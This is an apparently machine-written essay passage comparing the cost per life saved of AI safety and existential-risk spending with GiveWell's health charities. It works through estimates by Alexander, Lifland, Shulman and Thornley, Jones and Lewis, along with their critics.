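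Alexander comes closest of the three essayists to supplying the premise. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best health charities could save for $30 million. By his figures, AI safety spending saves more lives in expectation than those charities only if every $30 million lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in a million.

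That threshold is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 20%. A larger risk makes it easier to reach only if work on the problem removes some share of that risk, which the argument has not established.

Alexander thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, and that nobody can reliably calculate effects that small. Lifland disagreed with both claims. He argued that small effects are real even when they are hard to measure, since a single day's work by an average safety researcher must change the risk by some tiny amount. He also did not think it obvious that another $30 million would exceed the one-in-a-million threshold. His own rough estimates, which count only living people, put work on existential risk so close to the best alternatives that errors in the estimates could reverse their order.

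People who fund or follow the field have had similar doubts. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote on Twitter that the risk is hard to reduce, especially for AI, and that a donor may need to value future people to prefer AI safety to bed nets. In *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees that the case for reducing existential risk needs no elaborate philosophy, but he expects the typical person's efforts on AI to have sharply diminishing returns. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risks would do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as money given after tens of billions had been spent.

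Lifland was unsure about Todd's pattern. He thought AI safety was so young that early donors might not find any easy gains, and that it was unclear whether most past work had helped at all. By contrast, the measures for preventing pandemics are familiar, and someone who counts only living people should worry about a pandemic that kills 90% of them almost as much as about extinction. According to 80,000 Hours, governments could monitor waste water for new viruses, stockpile better protective equipment and install ultraviolet lights that sterilise indoor air. Some of this would save lives in ordinary outbreaks even if the worst pandemic never came.

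Alexander answered Lifland that most people, offered a choice between preventing the death of everyone they love and getting bigger cages for chickens, would not stop to compare costs. That is probably true, but it explains why the argument persuades people without showing that they should act on it. Alexander also conceded that his own concern rests on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that anyone recruiting people to the field should then disclose this, since the number of living people at risk would not be the whole reason for concern.

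The two disagree less about what society should do. Lifland accepts that the world as a whole should put more work into existential risks, and that this doesn't require longtermism. He doubts that concern for living people alone justifies telling a particular person to make a career of that work, when that person could save lives in other ways.

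## The case for government spending, from the value placed on citizens' lives

Governments can use cost-benefit analysis, a standard method, to check Lifland's concession that society should put more work into existential risks. Officials estimate what a policy is worth to citizens and compare that with its cost. A programme that saves lives passes if it costs less per life saved than citizens would pay for the extra safety. In the United States the limit is about $10 million a life, so even a small cut in a risk to the whole population can justify a very large budget, without counting future generations.

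### How agencies value a life

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure is not a price that anyone has put on their own certain death or on the life of a particular person.

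Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can infer it from behaviour. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,000 a year, they value a statistical life at $10 million. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

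Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list the values that US agencies placed on a life for 2021. The Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services used about $12 million.

Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the comparison. If a road safety rule costs $500 million and is expected to save 100 lives, it costs $5 million per life saved and passes, because that is less than the $11.8 million value placed on a life. If it were expected to save only 30 lives, it would fail, because it would cost about $16.7 million per life saved.

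Agencies also discount future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use yearly rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a life saved ten years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today.

### A $400 billion programme against three dangers

Carl Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley apply this method to AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They posted their argument in 2023 and have since revised it for a book. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

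They use Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is 1.85% per decade if every decade is equally dangerous.

A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five ninths of humanity, because there are fewer than 9 billion people. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is therefore at least 1.03%, or about 1% after allowing for people who die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

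Some of these inputs are on the high side. Ord's 10% for AI includes outcomes that most people might survive, and a full-scale nuclear war might kill fewer than 5 billion. But the calculation of benefits uses the assumption that the programme would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, about one eighteenth of the total. The 17% is used only to support that assumption.

Shulman and Thornley defend that assumption with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that resemble ours, differing only in what we are uncertain about. For the assumption to hold, the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 of these worlds. They consider this a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about how well each measure works.

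The rest is arithmetic. Five ninths of 0.1 percentage points is about 0.055 points, so for 330 million Americans:

expected lives saved = 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500

At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and that the benefit arrives only at the end. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

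By one estimate, about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

On these assumptions, the programme's benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost by a fairly small margin. If it lowered the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points, the benefit would fall below the cost. The result also depends on how officials value life. Health researchers often use a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. Updating that to $100,000 for inflation and growth gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the cost. At the original $50,000, the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass. They also think 0.5 points is a better estimate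 of the reduction than 0.1, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. Also using the main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate makes the benefit more than 20 times the cost.

### How much of the programme is for AI

The programme's budget shows which danger most of the money would address.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the 2023 US budget request, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
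| A network that monitors water and waste water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. Pandemic measures make up 94% of the itemised costs and AI about 3%. They don't divide the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk among the three dangers, so the programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

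The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, which provides a historical record that work on AI lacks.

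The same method can test the AI money separately. If a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10% risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove only about 0.15% of the AI risk. It is much easier to believe that the money would achieve this than a large reduction, but it is still a guess. A budget of $1 billion a year would be two and a half times the roughly $400 million the whole field spends annually now.

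### Jones's model of spending on AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, leaves out pandemics and nuclear war. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, a country could spend 5–10% of its income on safety every year until then and the benefit would still justify the cost, provided the spending removed the whole risk.

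It probably wouldn't, so Jones builds a model in which the money removes only part of it. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety. After a period of about ten years, there is a single chance that AI kills everyone. The person chooses how much to spend on safety in order to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, subject to c + x = y

Here y is income, x is safety spending and c is what remains for consumption. The satisfaction from consumption is u(c), and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if AI doesn't kill them, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The model excludes the lives of future generations.

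An extra dollar for safety means a little less consumption now and a slightly better chance of living to enjoy V. At the best level of spending, the loss and the gain from the last dollar are equal. Jones rewrites this condition as a product of three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The share of income spent on safety is s. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Taking low values for the other two factors, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, Jones gets:

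0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had weakened this to "could be optimal".

The full model uses a curve that relates spending to risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without spending, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these assumptions, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This is much higher than 1.8%, largely because effectiveness at that level of spending is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

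Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best budget (share of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
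| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He also runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Zero is the answer when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones finds that a country should spend nothing if:

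share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the fraction of a year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

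### A problem with the model's percentages

The model's budgets appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But a budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be that the model compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of cost removes the factor of ten from the condition above, so the baseline product drops from 3 to 0.3 and the best budget becomes zero.

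A simpler calculation gives the same answer. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per American. In the baseline, spending all of it lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even if the cost is only the $56,000 an average person consumes in a year, it is more than twice the benefit.

With the same correction, the rough estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year. That is still more than 100 times what the field spends now. The estimate depends on an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones says seems plausible but doesn't support with evidence.

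How much early spending reduces the risk therefore matters more than the value placed on a life. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, that spending must save an expected 10,000 American lives to be worth its cost, which means lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 33,000. On his baseline curve, it achieves only about a third of that reduction. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which makes money more than 20 times as effective as it is on Jones's curve, although most of their programme addresses pandemics.

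The curve may well underestimate what small budgets would achieve. Jones fixes its shape by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, which is weak evidence of what the first few billion dollars would do. Those might pay for obvious work that nobody has done, or much of the money might go to projects that make no difference.

Jones later published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). The chapter's abstract keeps the main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. He said he couldn't give the exact right number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

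### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones begins with the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of people giving up a lot of income to avoid a fairly small risk of death. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the chance of dying from AI is at least as large. An earlier study by Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

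Jones concedes the comparison has many limits. The pandemic's economic losses were fairly brief, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. Losing 4% of GDP in one year is also much easier for a country than spending 4% every year for a decade.

The economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised other differences in his conference remarks on the paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated July 2023, evidently a slip for 2025). He points out that COVID-19 was clearly killing people and that the cost of responding was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. People in 2020 could also lower their own risk immediately by staying at home, which they cannot do with AI.

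Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are easier to predict and its disasters more concrete, yet he estimates that the US spends only about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on reducing and preventing it. This could mean that Jones's budgets are unrealistic, or that governments spend too little on climate change as well.

### Whether the risk and the spending are well enough defined

Lashkari praises Jones for addressing an important question despite the lack of data, but he doubts several of the inputs. The probabilities come partly from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may depend on how the questions are worded. People also tend to give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind. He quotes critics who say the people who funded and phrased the main survey were already worried about extinction.

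Jones's baseline risk of 1% partly answers this, because it is a fifth of the 5% median in the 2023 survey. The researchers could be exaggerating the risk fivefold and his baseline would still hold. A much larger exaggeration would matter, since at a risk of 0.1% the best budget is zero even in Jones's unmodified model.

The model also treats safety spending as separate from AI development, but Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how companies develop AI. A rule that delays a powerful system, for example, might cost little public money but postpone new medicines and economic growth. Jones examined that trade-off in an earlier paper, and this calculation leaves it out. Safety research can also help development, since making AI more reliable can make it more profitable, so companies may pay for some of the research without government help.

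Lashkari lists mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of meaningful work as existential catastrophes that might not end in death. The value of a statistical life can't measure the harm from these.

### Using small-risk values for a danger to everyone

Most evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from small risks that people face separately, such as the extra danger of one job compared with another. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. Many people don't have $100,000, and those who do would have to give up things that matter more to them than what they would give up for the first $1,000.

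This is a bigger problem for Jones's opening calculation than for Shulman and Thornley's. Their programme lowers an American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 over ten years, or roughly 0.5 in 10,000 a year, which is close to the risk reductions that economists study. Jones's 1% is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 typical of those studies. His full model allows for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful than the last, but he still takes the value of life from studies of small risks.

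Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects their family, friends and country to survive them. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. If people would pay more to prevent a disaster that also kills their children, the usual values placed on a life are too low. Official guidance in the United States and Britain has recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accidents, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic should also count for more because it would be unpleasant.

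Lashkari's last doubt is that Jones averages over the possible outcomes as if their chances were known. Some people instead prefer a policy that does reasonably well under every probability they find plausible, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This might favour more safety spending, because the true risk could be high. But if the spending might do nothing, the worst case is that a government pays for it and gets no protection, so ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour a larger budget.

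### Ord's objections to the cost-benefit case

Ord commented at length on Shulman and Thornley's 2023 draft. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for living people could justify substantial government spending, but he didn't think the argument fully established this.

His main worry about the numbers was that the programme passed only narrowly on average. A government can fund its parts separately, and some will work better than others. If the average part only just passes, the weaker parts probably fail, and the justified budget is smaller than $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that measures can overlap. In their example, either of two measures alone would halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Once one has cut the risk to 0.5%, the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point.

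Ord also pointed out that the argument is weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and he thought its government valued each life at about a fifth as much. By his estimate, the same reduction in risk is worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain, so the programme would fall far short of passing a cost-benefit test there.

Thornley replied that the calculation was deliberately cautious. It used a cost rounded up by $80 billion, the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and it left out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. He thought each part might pass on its own with more reasonable assumptions. After the exchange he added a less cautious estimate to the paper. He also suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every country would gain.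 Thornley's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone, and would gain more if others joined.

They also disagreed about whether to mention future generations in public. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by the enormous number of possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices from today's citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support. They want governments to fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. For example, if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

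Ord agreed that governments shouldn't impose hugely unpopular sacrifices, but he thought this was a straw man, because someone can care about future generations and still accept limits on what the state may demand. He wanted to use cost-benefit analysis alongside appeals to future generations, because concern for the future motivates voters and politicians whom cost-benefit analysis bores or even repels. Political leaders can also persuade people to support a moral cause before it is popular, as some did in ending slavery.

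Thornley answered that cost-benefit analysis should determine which policies governments fund, but that campaigners could still use arguments about the future to win support for those policies. Ord concluded that their views were close. But the difference in budgets is larger than Ord first thought. He had suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on existential risks, and compared this with $400 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. The $400 billion covers a decade, so it is only about 0.13% of US GDP a year.

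### Why a pass doesn't put AI first

If AI safety work passes a cost-benefit test, it is worth more to citizens than it costs, so a government that isn't funding it is spending too little. Shulman and Thornley blame the shortfall on poor incentives. Anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit, and politicians win few votes by preventing disasters that most people don't expect. Jones sees a similar problem among AI companies, each of which has a reason to keep racing if its rivals do. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

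Road barriers, cleaner air and pandemic monitoring can all pass the same test, so passing it doesn't make AI the most important thing to fund. In principle, a government should fund every programme that passes. When it can't afford them all, it has to compare how much good the next dollar would do in each.

Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million for each expected American life saved, which is cheap by the standards of US regulation. If foreigners count too, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk saves at least 5 million expected lives at about $80,000 each. That is still far more than the few thousand dollars per life that the best health charities claim.

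## Cost per life saved: AI safety against the best health charities

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible needs a stricter test than a government does, because the same money could go to any other cause in the world. Lifland raised this point in 2022 against using the US government's limit to judge where people should give. The donor's measure is:

cost per life saved = spending ÷ (cut in probability × people killed)

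If $1 billion prevents 820,000 expected deaths by lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, each life costs about $1,200.

US agencies accept costs of $7 million or more per life saved, while the best health charities save a life for about $4,500. A donor who could give to those charities instead therefore has a limit per life roughly 1,500 times lower than the government's. But the donor counts people everywhere, about 25 times as many as live in the United States, so the donor's test is about 60 times as strict overall. Leaving out discounting, spending $1 billion is worthwhile for the US government if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 2.3 million, and for the donor if it lowers it by at least 1 in 37,000.

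### What a life costs at GiveWell's charities

GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives the average cost per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024. The average was $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments to Nigerian parents who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for bed nets.

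The cost per life saved has not risen with larger grants so far. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant, GiveWell's largest ever, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

These figures contain guesses too. GiveWell (2017) warns that many of its inputs rest on very limited data, and says it does not take its own estimates literally. In 2011 it examined another group's published cost-effectiveness figure and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. But researchers have run many high-quality studies of bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A supplements, and one high-quality study of the vaccination payments. Donors therefore have direct evidence that these programmes work, and they have no similar evidence for AI safety.

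### Lewis's estimate: $9,200 per year of life

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked what preventing extinction is worth to someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. He included every cause of extinction, not only AI, and counted years of life instead of lives.

He started with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38, and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce the risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

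One year's spending therefore lowers that year's risk by one in a million. Multiplying that by 247 billion years of life gives 247,000 years saved, at about $4,000 each. Lewis reports a slightly larger cut in risk, 1.3 in a million, and about 330,000 years saved, presumably because his model uses ranges instead of single values. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives $3,000 per year of life. Yet he reports a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

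The difference comes from how the model averages. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and is equally likely to save 100,000 or 900,000 years of life. It saves 500,000 years on average, so each expected year costs $2,000. Averaging the cost per year in the two cases, $10,000 and $1,111, gives $5,556 instead. The second method gives a higher answer because the cost per year is so high when the programme saves few years. A donor who wants to save as many expected years of life as possible should use the first method, so $3,000 is a better summary of Lewis's inputs than $9,200.

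Saving a life through GiveWell's charities costs $4,500. A young child whose life is saved might gain 60 years, so this is about $75 per year of life. Lewis's figures of $3,000 and $9,200 per year of life are 40 times and more than 120 times as high.

Lewis concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is cost-effective on a person-affecting view, but probably not the most cost-effective option. It compares well with extra health spending in rich countries, but badly with the best health charities in poor ones. He thought people should be suspicious if the cause that longtermists favour were also the best for people who ignore the future. But he didn't think that result would be outlandish for someone who considers extinction especially likely or especially easy to prevent.

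Raising only Lewis's risk estimate, from 1% to 10%, lowers the cost tenfold to $300 per year of life, which is still four times the cost at GiveWell's charities. Lewis took the other important input, the share of the risk that $1 billion a year removes, from a study of pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, so it isn't based on information about AI.

### Lifland's estimate: $375 per life

Lifland's 2022 comparison, which also counts only living people, puts AI safety well ahead of health charities.

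| Where the money goes | Lifland's cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risks in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (in equivalent human lives) |
| Pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Health charities | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The estimate didn't specify a period, so Lifland assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He took the size of the risk, 10%, from Ord. He also had to decide what "1%" meant, and read it as a hundredth of the risk, so that the spending lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9%:

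$3 billion ÷ (0.1% × 8 billion) = $375

If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost would be $37.50.

By these estimates, AI safety saves 12 times as many lives per dollar as health charities, but Lifland called the options approximately equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. A 12-fold difference between well-tested programmes would be enormous, but he thought these estimates were too weak to support a ranking.

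His other rows show how easily the order could change. The pandemic study he used estimates that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If the risk is 3%, that comes to $104,000 per life saved. Lifland considered this conservative and used $1,000, about 100 times less. For nuclear war, he said he was assuming the same tractability, but he reduced the $250 billion only tenfold. Reducing it a hundredfold, as he did for pandemics, would give $125 per life and make nuclear war cheaper to address than AI.

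The animal welfare figure assumes that animal charities do about ten times as much good as health charities, and Lifland warned that it depends heavily on how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's. The first row comes from a proposal for a fund that would spend $100 million to $1 billion to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Lifland later noted that the proposal relied partly on refuges, which might prevent human extinction but would not save most people alive today.

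### How wrong an estimate must be to change the ranking

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman proposed a $400 billion programme that passes the US government's test, but Thornley doesn't think such spending passes the donor's test. On their more optimistic assumptions, the programme would save one person alive today for about $9,000. Thornley pointed out that the same money would save about two people from malaria.

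A reader told him this was clearly wrong. Suppose, the reader said, that lowering existential risk by just one percentage point takes a second Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money. Then the cost is:

$26 billion ÷ (1% × 8 billion) = $325

This would save far more lives than GiveWell's charities, but it assumes that spending as much as the Manhattan Project cost would reduce the risk by a percentage point. That sum is only what it cost to build an atomic bomb. Thornley admitted that his own figure was also partly guesswork, since there is little evidence about how much any measure reduces existential risk.

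The table below shows how five estimates change if the true cut in probability is ten times larger or smaller than assumed. It converts Lewis's years of life into lives using his figure of 32.5 years per life. The Jones estimate uses his baseline curve relating safety spending to risk and counts everyone in the world.

| Estimate | Cost per life | Cut ten times larger | Cut ten times smaller | Change in the cut needed to match $4,500 |
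|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first $100 billion | $1.2 million | $120,000 | $12 million | 270 times larger |
| Lewis, all extinction risks | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | 22 times larger |
| Thornley, optimistic case | $9,000 | $900 | $90,000 | 2 times larger |
| Lifland, AI | $375 | $37.50 | $3,750 | 12 times smaller |
| Second Manhattan Project | $325 | $32.50 | $3,250 | 14 times smaller |

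A tenfold change reverses the ranking only in Thornley's case. If the risk reduction were ten times smaller, Lifland's estimate and the Manhattan Project figure would still be slightly below the $4,500 benchmark, though the difference would be too small to be meaningful. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so which estimate a donor uses matters much more than a tenfold error in any one of them.

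Two inputs account for nearly all of the difference between Lewis's and Lifland's estimates. Lewis's figure for the risk is a tenth of Lifland's. He also assumes that removing a hundredth of the risk costs $1 billion a year for a century, or $100 billion in total, while Lifland assumes $3 billion.

An editor of AI safety research who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation tried to avoid guessing the cut in one step. He assumed a 6% chance that AI destroys the world and measures that would remove a tenth of that risk. He then gave people a 10% chance of identifying those measures and a 10% chance of carrying them out successfully:

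8 billion × 6% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 480,000 lives

At $4,000 for each life saved from malaria, such an effort is worth up to $1.92 billion. The editor thought even this was too optimistic, because it may be impossible to give an AI exactly the intended goal, engineers rarely succeed at the first attempt, and companies have strong economic reasons to keep building more capable systems. If the last two chances are 1% each instead of 10%, the effort saves only 4,800 lives in expectation and is worth $19 million.

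A reader replied that avoiding the worst accidents doesn't require an AI with exactly the right goals, and that gradual progress might allow several attempts. The reader also pointed out that the editor had used some of the same obstacles to argue against both 10% chances. The editor accepted that his reasons were the weakest part of the argument, though he still thought the technical and political problems both looked very hard. Splitting the guess into parts makes this kind of disagreement easier to find, but it doesn't supply evidence for the parts, and multiplying several cautious-sounding guesses can produce almost any answer.

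### What happens as spending grows

The cost of saving a life through AI safety probably rises with spending, because donors fund the best projects first. In a newsletter for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd guessed that the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion to remove and the next more than $100 billion. For a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about $120 per life for the first point and at least $1,200 for the second.

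Another calculation uses the rule of thumb that every doubling of effort removes the same share of a problem. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, sets that share at 5% of the remaining risk, based on a suggestion in a forum comment.

Suppose people have spent $2 billion on AI safety so far, a 5% risk of extinction remains, and each doubling of total spending removes 5% of the remaining risk. Spending another $2 billion then lowers the risk to 4.75%, at about $100 per life saved. The next doubling takes $4 billion and costs about $200 per life. The sixth takes the total from $64 billion to $128 billion and costs about $4,000 per life, slightly less than the best health charities spend to save one. The seventh costs about $8,500 per life. If each doubling removes only 0.5% of the remaining risk, the first costs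 nearly $1,000 per life, and health charities become cheaper once total spending reaches about $16 billion.

The same donor could therefore be right to fund AI safety now and health charities later. Returns to health spending also diminish, but GiveWell doesn't seem close to running out of good grants. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expected to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, which is too high because the 86,000 covers only grants made mainly to prevent deaths. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026 and at least $2.5 billion for malaria alone from 2027 to 2032.

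### Evidence on what safety work achieves

The student wrote of the 5% figure that "Nobody has measured it empirically." This is partly because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) notes, nobody can run a randomised trial in which some worlds receive safety research and others don't. Researchers could instead study intermediate steps, for example by testing whether lobbying leads to safety laws, or by comparing people who narrowly got into a training programme with people who narrowly missed out. Few organisations have done this, and someone would still have to guess how much a new law or a trained researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe.

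The same post, written for the grant evaluator SoGive a few years before it was published, tries to estimate cost-effectiveness from the whole field's work to date. It assumes that this work has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. It also assumes that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked in it for an average of three to seven years. Each reduction of 0.01 percentage points would then have cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, or about $2 to $1,500 per life if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

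Even the top of that range is well below $4,500, but the calculation assumes that the field has achieved something. The lower limit of 0.01 points is based on a judgement that the effect is "not completely insignificant". The average effect of past work may also be a poor guide to the effect of additional spending.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* has a much worse version of the averaging problem in Lewis's model. In its results table, the median cost of cutting risk by 0.01 percentage points is about $27 million, or $33 per life, while the mean cost is $94 billion, or $114,000 per life. Averaging the risk removed per dollar instead, which suits a donor counting expected lives, gives a cost of only about $9 per life. The same assumptions can therefore put AI safety far ahead of health charities or far behind them, depending on the averaging method.

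Safety work may also do nothing or cause harm. Readers of the student's post argued that some past research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on today's models may draw people away from the problems of more capable ones. *Thresholds* adds that concern about AI may have convinced less scrupulous people that AI would be powerful and worth investing in. People from the community that worried early about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

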